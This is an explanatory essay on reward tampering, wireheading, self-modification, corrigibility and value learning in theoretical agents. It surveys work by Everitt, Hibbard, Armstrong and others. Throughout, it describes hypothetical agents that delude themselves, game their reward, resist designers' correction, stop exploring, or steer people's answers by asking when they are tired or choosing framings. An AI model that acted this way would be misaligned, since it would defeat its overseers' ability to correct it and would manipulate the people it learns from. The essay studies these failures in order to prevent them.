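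Under Hibbard's remedy, the reward function receives the agent's belief state instead of the camera image. The agent remembers visiting the tile and believes the real diamond is still where it was, so it gets no reward for the fakes. Everitt and colleagues conclude that this solves the problem if the reward function accurately determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete.

That is hard because an agent's beliefs may not come in a readable form. The belief state could be a list of probabilities, but it could also be the internal state of a neural network. Everitt and colleagues imagine two models that both assign a 90 per cent probability to state 1 and 10 per cent to state 2. One stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function made for the first model would treat state 2 as the likely one if it were applied to the second. An agent could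 exploit this kind of error without deceiving itself, by getting into a situation where its beliefs are accurate but the reward function wrongly scores them as success.

The beliefs also have to contain the relevant information, and they can do so only if observations sometimes reveal progress on the task. Training a model to predict future observations teaches it to track the diamond only if the diamond might affect what the agent sees later. In the grid it might, because the view is clear at the start and the agent can always clear it again. If the fakes were permanent, a model could perfectly predict every image after they filled the view without representing the real diamond, and its beliefs would then lack the information the reward function depends on.

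Designers can reduce this problem by rewarding the agent only when its beliefs clearly show that the task is complete. The agent then has a reason to gather evidence of its success, if such evidence is available.

Using beliefs also helps because the reward function no longer needs its own camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent sharing a camera with the reward function needs the images for planning, so it has some reason to keep the camera clear. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

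*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted sum to cope with noisy sensors, in a setting where the agent isn't trying to fool anyone. The agent's task has several stages, and its sensors leave it unsure which stage it has reached. The reward for each step is the sum of the rewards for every possible change of stage, each weighted by its probability.

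### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function could also use the agent's whole history, which records every action, including any visits to the tile with the fakes. Everitt and colleagues observe that if some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that rewards only an agent that acts in that way. In the grid, it would reward the agent for going one step up, then to the right, and then stopping.

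This works, but it isn't much use, because anyone able to write such a reward function could more easily program the moves directly. A useful reward function would reward success however the agent achieved it, which would require working out from the history which diamonds were real. Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, argued that a utility function over histories could punish actions that look like wireheading, but that the agent would exploit any flaw in the rules. He proposed defining utility over the agent's actions and the program that the world runs on. The agent would still use its observations to rule out programs, but they wouldn't count directly towards its utility.

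The post *save the princess a tale of aixi and utility* replies that the two approaches can express the same goals. For any utility function over worlds, there is one over histories that leads to the same choices, because the agent can average the utility of the worlds that fit each history. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that an agent's beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise.

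The difference is how hard the utility function is to write. The post describes designers who assign high utility to the actions and observations that go with rescuing a damsel in distress, and end up with an agent that rescues a princess in *Super Mario*. The post also gives a proof that an agent with a "well-specified" utility function won't build a delusion box, but the proof assumes that the designers have already solved most of the problem by identifying every world where a box is possible and assigning no utility to using it.

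*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is more explicit about the drawback. Rewriting a reward that depends on unobserved states as one that depends on the history preserves expected utility but makes the reward function more complex. The case for using beliefs is therefore practical, since the agent has already done much of the work of interpreting its history. Everitt and colleagues say future experiments will have to show which kind of reward function is easier to design or train, and suggest that the best may combine the two.

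### When a general utility function has a best policy

When an agent's goal is a general utility function instead of rewards, it may have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once and gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. Pressing it one step later always gives more utility, but never pressing it gives none, so no policy is best.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) proved that a version of AIXI has an optimal policy for any continuous utility function over histories. A utility function is continuous if a long enough opening part of a history fixes its utility as precisely as one likes. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because the agent might still press the button however long it has waited. Hibbard's utilities form a continuous function when the agent adds them up over time, because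 each is between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less and less.

Some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing observations partway through a history. Researchers usually treat the probability lost this way as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what happens next, and they examine a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

Whether the end of a history means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history each time. The first step has a weight of 1/2, and each later step counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the end of the history means death, always taking the risky action is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, and the lowest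 possible reward is 1, then even the worst continuation gives 1 per step, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just like death.

These results let designers give an AIXI-like agent a much wider range of goals, but they don't show which goals are safe. An agent that wants to observe high rewards can also have a continuous utility function, and its best policy may be to use the delusion box.

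### The model itself

Hibbard notes that the *r* in his utility function is the variable in the agent's model, not the one in the world. This makes no difference in his first example, because the agent can overwrite its readings but can't change its model. Suppose another action made the model certain that *r* was always 1. The agent could then guess 1 at every step and get a perfect score from the altered model, while being right only about half the time. Everitt and colleagues' remedy has the same weakness, because it depends on a stable relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs. Hibbard argues separately that his agent wouldn't modify its own utility function, but the two examples don't test whether an agent would alter its model to get a better score.

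## What happens when the agent scores futures with its current model?

Under current-model scoring, Hibbard's agent would reject the action that makes its model certain that the hidden variable *r* is always 1. Scored with the model the agent has while planning, that action gets about 0.5 per step, while leaving the model alone and guessing properly gets 1. The agent can still predict that the altered model would give it a perfect score, but that score no longer counts in favour of the change.

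In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues write the remedy as a change to one subscript. An agent that plans at step k and wants the rewards it will later receive tries to maximise

sum over t from k+1 to m of R(S_t; Θ_t)

An agent that scores with its current reward function tries to maximise

sum over t from k+1 to m of R(S_t; Θ_k)

Here t is a future step, m is the last step, and S_t is the state of the world at step t. Θ_t stands for the settings of the reward function at step t, which determine what it rewards. The reward function R takes a state and settings and returns a reward. In the first sum, the settings can change from step to step, so the agent can raise the total by changing them. In the second, they stay as they were at step k. The agent can't tamper with those settings because they were already in place when it chose its action.

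Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, describes this as a difference between use and mention. In the study of language, "Paris is large" uses the word "Paris", while "'Paris' has five letters" only mentions it. An agent that tries to maximise whatever its utility module will output treats the module as one more object in the world, and may find that changing the module is the easiest way to get a high output. An agent that uses the module applies its current module to the futures it predicts. Similarly, a shopper who has to bring home whatever is on the list at the end of the trip can finish early by crossing everything out, but this doesn't help a shopper who has read the list and wants milk and rice.

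### Proof before rewriting

Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, because he wanted a machine that could rewrite all of its own code, including its utility function. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a design with one part that deals with the environment and another that searches for proofs. The machine rewrites its code only after proving that, according to its current utility function, switching to the new code at a given moment is worth more than keeping the old code.

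Leaving the old code running keeps the search going, so the comparison already includes any better rewrite the search would find later. Suppose one rewrite would end the search and is worth 10, while continuing to search would lead to a rewrite worth 13 after accounting for the delay. The machine can't prove that the first rewrite is worth more than continuing to search, so it keeps searching.

Under the same rule, the machine may replace its utility function only with one that is provably better by the current function's standard. A machine whose utility function rewards proving theorems can't switch to a function that returns the maximum for everything, unless the switch would lead it to prove more theorems.

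Requiring proof means the machine has to pass over any improvement it can't prove, however good. The rule also doesn't make the original goal sensible. In Schmidhuber's standard example, utility is the expected sum of rewards that arrive as input, and he remarks that in some environments such a machine does best by becoming stupid. If the highest reward comes from repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This scores well under the old utility function, as using a delusion box would.

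Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, was worried about rewards themselves. He argued that a reward-seeking agent would alter its environment to get reward, whether or not it had done what its designers intended. His observation-utility maximizer receives no reward at all. It has a utility function U over whole histories of actions and observations, and it chooses the action with the highest value of

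sum over h of P(h | past, action) · U(h)

where h is a possible complete history and P is its probability given the past and the action. Some of these histories contain an action that replaces U with a function that always returns 1. The present U still scores them, along with everything the agent would do or neglect afterwards. If U gives credit for delivering parcels, it gives little to a history in which the agent rewrites U and then stands still.

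Scoring futures with the current model deals with changes to U, but an agent whose U depends only on observations may still have an incentive to use a delusion box. So designers need to protect both U and the information it evaluates. Hibbard's model-based utility was meant to protect the information.

The remedy has several names. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) calls it current utility optimization, traces the idea through writers including Yudkowsky, Hibbard and Yampolskiy, and builds it into a practical learning algorithm.

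### Would the agent choose a different successor?

Hibbard asked whether an agent that has no wish to delude itself might turn itself into one that does. In his setup, a policy is a rule that takes the history so far and outputs two things: an action, and the policy that will run at the next step. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

Here u(h) is the utility of the history h, and a′ and π′ are the action and the successor that the policy π picks after h. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent averages over possible observations. Let π* be the policy that always picks the action and successor with the highest value. Hibbard proved that π* always picks itself as its successor.

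The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history π* did better by handing over to a different policy. Then the other policy would have to be worth strictly more than π* after some next observation. But π* would also be choosing at that point from every available action and successor, including the ones the other policy would choose, so π* can't be worth less.

Hibbard's result has three conditions. The discount must stay constant. The environment must not be able to read or write the agent's program, which excludes the mortal agents that Orseau and Ring studied. The agent must change its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends this last condition by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

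The result holds for any utility function, including that of an agent that uses the delusion box.

Hibbard points out that the agent can still improve its predictions. For example, an agent might think a door is locked with probability 0.5, while a rival model puts the probability at 0.9. A forecast's error is its squared distance from the truth, with locked counted as 1 and unlocked as 0. The agent's current model always has an error of 0.25. If the agent used that model to predict the rival's average error, it would get 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, so it would never switch. But if the door was locked on nine of the last ten days, the rival's average error over those days was only 0.09. An agent therefore has to judge a new prediction model against its history, as Hibbard's agents already do when they learn. It can't judge a new utility function this way, because past events can't show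 that it ought to have wanted something else unless its designers built it to treat some events as evidence about what to want.

### Three ways to value the future

Hibbard showed that an agent can be optimal without modifying itself. His result doesn't rule out another policy that the agent scores equally well but that makes a disastrous change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) sought a guarantee that covered every optimal policy. They let the agent replace its policy or utility function with almost any other at any step. No real agent has that much power over itself, but a proof that such an agent won't misuse this power also covers agents with less.

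Their example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. It gets back the state of the board and a reward that depends on whether the move was legal and whether anyone has just won. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. The paper compares three kinds of agent that might find this bug:

- The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have then.
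- The ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later moves, whatever it does to itself.
- The realistic agent also scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its later moves from the policy it will actually have.

Some invented numbers show how they differ. Suppose that by the original utility function, honest play earns 0.6 per step. After typing the command, the program has no reason to prefer one move to another, and its careless play earns 0.1. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady income of x per step has a total value of 10x. Counting from the step after the decision:

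| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Plays on |

The paper has a theorem for each row. For the hedonistic agent, always setting the utility function to 1 is an optimal policy, whatever else the agent does in the world, because it gives the maximum score at every step. At worst, the agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving its scores. It could also become indifferent to being switched off, and the paper doesn't settle when to expect each outcome.

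The ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two policies that behave alike in the world, even if they change the agent in different ways. It has no incentive to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so, and may wreck its own circuits by accident.

The realistic agent may also modify itself, but every policy it adopts will keep choosing actions that are optimal under the original utility function. The proof goes forward one step at a time. If a successor would act worse than the original policy after some possible observation, choosing it would lower expected utility, so an optimal policy would not have chosen it. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor could still contain terrible instructions for situations it will never be in.

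This theorem lets designers leave self-modification out of the utility function. In fact, its proof assumes that neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves. Leaving self-modification out is convenient because a penalty for it would need exceptions for harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that much of this follows from the definitions. A realistic agent maximises its original utility function, so it is "nearly tautological" that it does well according to that function. They also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. Their result covers only changes to the agent. A realistic chess program won't rewrite its utility function, but it might still rewrite the chessboard software to reward it for games it hasn't won.

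A realistic agent resists correction. If the designers mistakenly rewarded it for capturing pieces when they wanted it to win, it would expect to capture fewer pieces after the repair, so it would try to prevent the repair. It may also remove parts of itself that its designers included on purpose. Designers often make an agent try random actions so that it keeps learning about the world, and if those actions lower its expected utility, it has a reason to stop taking them. If it learns its goals by replacing its utility function as evidence comes in, it has a reason to stop learning them.

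### When the standard changes anyway

An agent's standard can change without the agent touching it, because designers correct mistakes and hardware breaks. At each step, an agent with current-model scoring plans by the standard it has then, so it may work towards something on Monday and undo it on Wednesday. This conflict between an agent's present plan and what its later self will prefer is called time inconsistency.

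On Monday, the agent that has to index an archive of letters has a model in which the designers want the letters sorted by date. On Wednesday, the designers will explain that they want the letters sorted by sender, and will update the model. The agent can predict this, and what it does on Monday depends on how it treats the prediction.

The agent could take the change into account. It foresees that from Wednesday it will sort by sender, which its Monday model scores poorly, so it has a reason to miss the meeting or make its model impossible to edit. Or it could ignore the change and plan as though it would keep sorting by date all week. The meeting then makes no difference to its plans, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. On Wednesday it gets the new model and starts again, having wasted two days.

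Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent TI-considering and the second TI-ignoring, where TI stands for time inconsistency. They point out that Steve Omohundro assumes the first kind when he argues that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals. The second kind comes from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

The TI-considering agent is the 2016 paper's realistic agent under a new name, and the TI-ignoring agent reasons much as the ignorant agent did. Ignorance was a defect in the 2016 paper, because an agent that doesn't care about changes to itself may damage itself. The same indifference is useful in the later paper, because such an agent has no reason to stop its designers from correcting it. Both judgements seem right, and Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters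 more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it.

A TI-considering agent also needs more computation than a TI-ignoring one, because it has to work backwards from the last step to find out what each later version of itself would do under every standard it might then have. A TI-ignoring agent picks the best plan by its present standard and never has to predict how that standard will change. Among ordinary learning algorithms, Q-learning may be TI-ignoring by nature, because it values an action on the assumption that the best available action will follow it. Some versions of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the action actually taken next, may be TI-considering.

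### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in another version of their diamond grid, where the agent can push rocks into the goal area as well. The designers want diamonds. At each step the agent's reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each of the two settings is either +1 or −1, and each has its own tile in the grid. When the agent steps on one of these tiles, its setting flips. A user stands directly in the agent's way, but the agent can walk around them. If the agent passes through the user's tile, the user corrects the settings to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the settings are reversed, so they reward rocks.

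The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, the rewards per step are:

| In the goal area | Original settings (rocks +1, diamonds −1) | Corrected settings (rocks −1, diamonds +1) | Both settings at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | −1 | 3 |

A standard reward-learning agent seeks the highest reward it can receive under any settings, which is 3. It steps on the diamond tile to make both settings +1, then collects everything. This is worth −1 by the designers' standard, shown in the middle column.

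The TI-considering agent scores every future by the original settings. If it passes the user, it will later want the diamond and collect only that, which scores −1. If it makes both settings +1, it will later collect all three objects, which scores 1. If it leaves the settings alone, it will collect the rocks, which scores 2. So it walks around the user, keeps off the tiles and gathers rocks. It avoids the user's correction without tampering with the settings, and the designers get −2, less than they get from the standard agent.

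The TI-ignoring agent also starts out wanting rocks and scores its plans by the original settings. But it expects to gather rocks whatever happens to the settings, so it sees no benefit in a detour around the user or a trip to the tiles. It takes the direct route through the user, who corrects the settings. From then on, the agent wants diamonds and gathers them.

This is the intended behaviour, but it depends on where the user is standing. The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would deliver rocks until somebody came to correct it.

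### What the reward function must not do

To find out how general these results are, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its rewards. For the standard agent, one arrow runs from its action to the later settings, and a second runs from those settings to the reward. Current-model scoring removes the second arrow, because the later settings no longer determine the rewards that the agent counts.

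The TI-considering agent still has a longer path, in which its action affects its later settings, those settings affect its later actions, and those actions affect the world that it cares about now. This is why it protects its settings. The TI-ignoring agent has no such path because it plans as though its later actions will follow its present settings. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. An arrow means that one variable may depend on another, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

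The argument needs some arrows to be missing, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the reward function.

The reward function must be **private**, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption fails if others can read the agent's code and respond to it. An agent might then change its reward function to convince a partner that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose the grid had a gate that opened only for agents whose settings favoured diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent that wanted rocks behind the gate might change its settings to get through, expecting to keep gathering rocks, but once inside it would want diamonds. Ignoring time inconsistency doesn't protect the agent here, and makes it easier for the agent to mispredict what it will do after the change.

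The reward function must also be **state-based**, meaning that the reward for a step may depend on the state of the world at that step but not on the settings in force at the time. A reward function that rewards the agent for having generous settings later on would break this rule. An agent that scored futures with it would favor those in which generous settings had replaced its current ones.

The TI-considering agent needs a third assumption, that the reward function is **uninformative** about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might change its settings because it could learn something useful from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem if it assumes that its later selves won't observe their settings.

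If all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent can only aim to preserve its reward function. The first two are enough to ensure that a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions won't fully hold in many settings, and suggest judging case by case how badly they fail and what the consequences are.

### The model that says what happened

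A fixed reward function isn't enough to prevent self-delusion if the agent can change what produces the function's input. Under Hibbard's remedy, that input is the belief state, which comes from the agent's predictive model, the part of its world model that forecasts observations.

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the diamond is in the goal area, and a new model stores this belief as (0.1, 0.9) instead of (0.9, 0.1). If the reward function returns the first number, the reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1. To get 0.9 again, the agent would have to become 90 per cent sure that the diamond was *not* in the goal area, and the simplest way to do that is to push the diamond out. The new model has therefore reversed the agent's goal, even though the world and the reward function haven't changed.

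This is time inconsistency again, and agents can respond in the same two ways. A TI-considering agent foresees that its later self would push the diamond out, so it may want to keep its predictive model as it is. It could also let the model change and alter the reward function to match, so that the function rewards the second number instead. Ordinary further training changes a predictive model just as tampering does, so such an agent might resist training that would make its predictions more accurate if the training also changed how it stored its beliefs.

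A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will interpret all its future observations with its present model. It has no reason to influence the later model, provided the reward function is fixed, the model affects the world only through the agent's actions, and the agent doesn't expect its later selves to treat their models as evidence about the world. It also won't guard against an accidental reversal like the one above, so the designers would have to check after each round of training that the reward function still interpreted the beliefs correctly.

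An agent can in principle be of one kind towards its reward function and of the other towards its predictive model. The archive agent shows why designers have to think about both. If current-model scoring covers only its model of the designers, the agent can still edit its record of the archive until every letter appears in the index. To prevent this, the agent has to use its current version of both:

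sum over t from k+1 to m of R(B_t^k; Θ_k)

B_t^k is the belief that the predictive model from step k would form at step t. An agent considering forging the record uses its current model to predict that the letters will still be unindexed afterwards, and scores the plan accordingly. Everitt and colleagues combine the two protections in a TI-ignoring agent, and conclude that under their assumptions it has no reason to tamper with its reward function or the information that function receives. They add that this doesn't ensure that the reward function is good, and that the agent will pursue a mistaken one just as steadily.

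## How can an agent keep learning what people want without steering what it learns?

An agent that scores futures with its current model has no reason to corrupt that model, but it may also have no reason to improve it. For example, the drone discussed earlier has to bring a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. Its current utility function is the average of two others, one that gives 1 for a delivery to the home and one that gives 1 for a delivery to the workplace, so either delivery scores 0.5. If the drone could give up 0.1 utility to find out where the customer is, it would then go to the right place, but its current utility function would still give that delivery only 0.5. The drone would therefore score finding out as a net loss of 0.1. *Value learners & wireheading* concludes that the drone has to score its plans with the utility function it will have after it looks.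 That function gives the delivery 1, so the plan of finding out and then delivering scores 0.9.

An agent that judges by its later values may arrange to learn values that are easy to satisfy, much as the archive agent edited its model of the designers to get an easier goal. But if the agent judges by its present values, it may refuse to learn better ones.

### The value learner

Dewey's value learner judges by its later values. Its designers supply a pool of possible utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how probable it is that U is the correct one after the history h. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

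sum over h of P(h | past, action) · [sum over U of P(U | h) · U(h)]

The part in square brackets scores a complete history by averaging the utility functions in the pool, each weighted by its probability given that history. The LessWrong entry *value learning* compares this agent to AIXI, which weighs possible environments in a similar way. The designers don't have to know the correct utility function, but they must specify what counts as evidence for it.

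Whether the agent steers what it learns depends mostly on that rule. *Value learners & wireheading* points out that the part in brackets is itself a fixed utility function over histories, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting the rule. But it will bring about whatever history the rule scores highly. If the rule accepts a person's "yes" as proof no matter how the agent obtained it, the agent has a reason to obtain the "yes" that makes its work easiest.

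### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines this problem with an example from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent can either bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks the correct utility function is equally likely to count cakes or deaths. Before acting, it can ask which is correct, and it will accept the answer completely.

In the naive version, the agent uses its present probabilities to score what it will do after asking. If it hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it hears "death", it will kill three people, which it now values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, because it now values that more than baking one cake. Not asking is therefore worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask.

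This repeats the drone's mistake, which a value learner avoids. If the agent judges each outcome by the values it will have after hearing the answer, the cake is worth 1 and the deaths are worth 3, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Armstrong warns that the mistake is easy to make without noticing. It takes only a small change to the formula, which is to use the probability that a utility function is correct given the evidence so far and the next action, instead of the probability that it is correct in a particular future.

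The value learner also fails in the sophisticated version, where it has already worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will value only cakes and will bake one, which is worth 1. If it doesn't ask, the rule leaves its values evenly split, so it kills three people and scores 1.5. So again it doesn't ask, even though it knows what the answer would be, because under its rule the answer counts only if somebody gives it.

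If the agent could make three cakes or cause one death, it would have a strong incentive to ask. Hearing "cake" would raise the value of three cakes from 1.5 to 3, so it would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to hear it. It could get that answer without lying. Armstrong suggests it might ask people when they were tired, or choose its examples carefully. In the trolley problem, for instance, people tend to react differently to diverting a train onto one person and to pushing someone in front of it, though the two cases are formally similar. An agent that generalises from simple cases could present only those that lead to the conclusion it prefers.

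### No expected change

Ordinary beliefs about facts don't leave room for this kind of steering. The agent waiting for a parcel couldn't change its average later belief by telephoning. For the same reason, an agent that is certain to hear "yes" must already believe whatever "yes" would tell it. Armstrong proposed to require the same of values. For every utility function u and every action a,

expected later P(u is correct), given a = present P(u is correct)

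He called this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn under this condition. Asking may move the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, as long as the agent thinks the two results are equally likely. The sophisticated agent breaks the condition because asking would certainly move that probability from 0.5 to 1. If it met the condition, it would already value only cakes, so it would bake one whether or not it asked and would gain nothing by staying silent.

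When a statement mixes facts with values, the condition can hold and the agent can still have an incentive to avoid learning. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether it should make cake or death, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can make three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard, and will find out which is which before it acts. With its values evenly split, it will make three of the easy one, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is ready to say that the correct value is the hard one. If the agent listens, it will make one of the hard one, which is worth 1, so it would rather not listen. But the statement doesn't favour cake over death, so the expected probability of each stays at 0.5, as the condition requires.

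The statement does change the probabilities given a further fact. If cakes are easy, it moves the probability that cake is correct from 0.5 to 0, and if cakes are hard, it moves it to 1. The two changes cancel out in the average. Armstrong therefore extended the condition to every fact h:

expected later P(u is correct | h), given a = present P(u is correct | h)

An agent that expects to hear the statement must now believe, before hearing it, that cake is wrong if cakes are easy to make. It will make the hard thing whether or not it hears the statement, so it has no reason to avoid hearing it.

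Such an agent would never avoid free information, and would look for information about values only to make better decisions. Armstrong didn't know how to build one, and he wasn't sure an agent would still be usable if a condition had to hold for every fact. Designers might also want the agent to be especially keen to learn at first. Adding that eagerness would upset the balance, because the agent might then avoid a person likely to make it doubt what earlier teachers had told it.

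### Which parent to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues turned these ideas into properties of a learning process. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever reward function the parent names. The banker's reward function will yield 10 and the doctor's 1. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say.

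| What the child believes | What the choice of parent affects | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | The answer in some cases, but not on average | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The answer | Riggable |

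A process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to learn, on average. It is uninfluenceable if learning the reward function amounts to learning a fact about the environment. In that case each possible environment μ has its own fixed probabilities for the correct reward function R, and the agent only finds out which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

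The middle row of the table doesn't fit this formula. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of it, so the banker's reward function must be correct. But a child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes equally certain of that, so the banker's reward function must also be wrong in the same environment.

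A riggable learning process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions. In the bottom row, the child still asks her and gets 10 − 1 = 9, because asking the father would earn only 1. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, in which it passes up a policy that would certainly have done better under every reward function it might learn. They also proved that any riggable process leads to such a sacrifice after some relabelling of its reward functions.

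Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays in a game of chess. On heads it plays white and gets a reward if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 1/2 chance of ending up with each reward function whatever it does. But it will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. As with the mixed statement about cakes, the average stays the same while the link between the goal and a particular fact changes, which here is the side the agent plays.

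Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. Uninfluenceability therefore protects the goal only if the agent also has sensible beliefs about what its actions change. If the chess agent believed the swap would also reverse the coin, so that heads became tails, it would think the swap changed which side it played but not its reward function. The reward function would depend only on how the coin would land without the swap, which is a fixed fact. The process would then be uninfluenceable, but the agent would still make the swap and lose on purpose.

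### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to combine value learning with the convenience of rewards in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, a judge looks at the state of the world and gives a reward equal to that state's true utility, but the agent's sensor may distort the reward before the agent receives it. The agent aims for high true utility and uses the reward only as evidence about the true utility function.

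This change alone does not prevent wireheading. Suppose a chess agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. Both give 0 to a neutral position, but the first, with probability 2/3, gives −1 to a lost game, and the second, with probability 1/3, gives +1. The agent can lose on purpose and jam its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function gives 1 to a lost game, so the agent will conclude that this function is correct and that losing was worth 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that, without further limits, the agent's expected utility always equals the reward it expects to observe, so it wireheads just as a reward-seeker does.

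The proposed remedy compares two of the agent's predictions. B(r | s) is the probability that the sensor will report reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given the agent's beliefs about utility functions. The agent may take an action only if the two are equal for every reward and every state the action might lead to. With the sensor jammed in a lost game, B(1 | s) = 1 but C(1 | s) = 1/3, so the rule forbids the plan. Losing with an accurate sensor is allowed, but its expected utility is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

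The theorem is that, for any permitted action, the agent's value reduces to

V(a) = sum over s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The observed reward has dropped out. To see why, take the agent's average later belief in a utility function u after it reaches the state s:

sum over r of B(r | s) · C(u) · C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)

When B(r | s) equals C(r | s), they cancel. The remaining terms C(r | s, u) add to 1, which leaves C(u), the belief the agent started with. This is conservation of expected ethics, applied separately to each state the action might produce. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk, where deciding to look shouldn't change a person's belief about whether there is any, but seeing the milk should.

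The toy problem used to test the idea had 20 states, each pairing one of five conditions of the world with one of four sensors. One sensor was accurate, one reversed the sign of the reward, one always read −3 and one always read 3. The reward-seeking agent always chose the sensor stuck at 3. The restricted agent used two states with accurate sensors to work out the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions. Under most settings, the restriction then allowed it to choose only states with accurate sensors.

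The method is attractive because designers don't have to list the ways of tampering or interpret the agent's model of the world. They only have to query its probabilities. But they do need some states in which they know the sensor is accurate, and a suitable set of candidate utility functions. The theorem also covers only an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Such an agent can't use what it learns, so it doesn't face the hardest part of the dilemma, which is learning new values while acting on old ones. Everitt and Hutter left the extension to many steps as an open question.

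### Paying the agent not to care

Armstrong's own way around the difficulty was to give up on probabilities over utility functions and make the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When the designers replace its utility function u with v, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change fails)

The first expectation subtracts the utility the agent expects under its new values, and the second adds what it would have expected under the old ones. Suppose the archive agent expects 10 from sorting letters by date and 4 from sorting them by sender. If the designers switch it to sorting by sender, its expected utility is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10, the same as without the switch. If it first finds a way to make sorting by sender worth 9, it gets 9 − 9 + 10, which is still 10. So it has no reason to prevent the change, invite it or choose an easier one. The formula requires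 a tiny chance that the signal for the change gets blocked, so that it is possible for the change to fail.

Armstrong proved that this agent acts only on u before the change and only on v afterwards. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that making an agent indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making it behave as if the event will never happen. The agents that ignored time inconsistency behaved in much the same way.

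Indifference has other drawbacks. An indifferent agent sorting an archive by date would destroy every record of who sent the letters if doing so let it date one more letter, even if it knew that the senders would matter tomorrow. It also has no incentive to learn what people want or to maintain the equipment they use to correct it.

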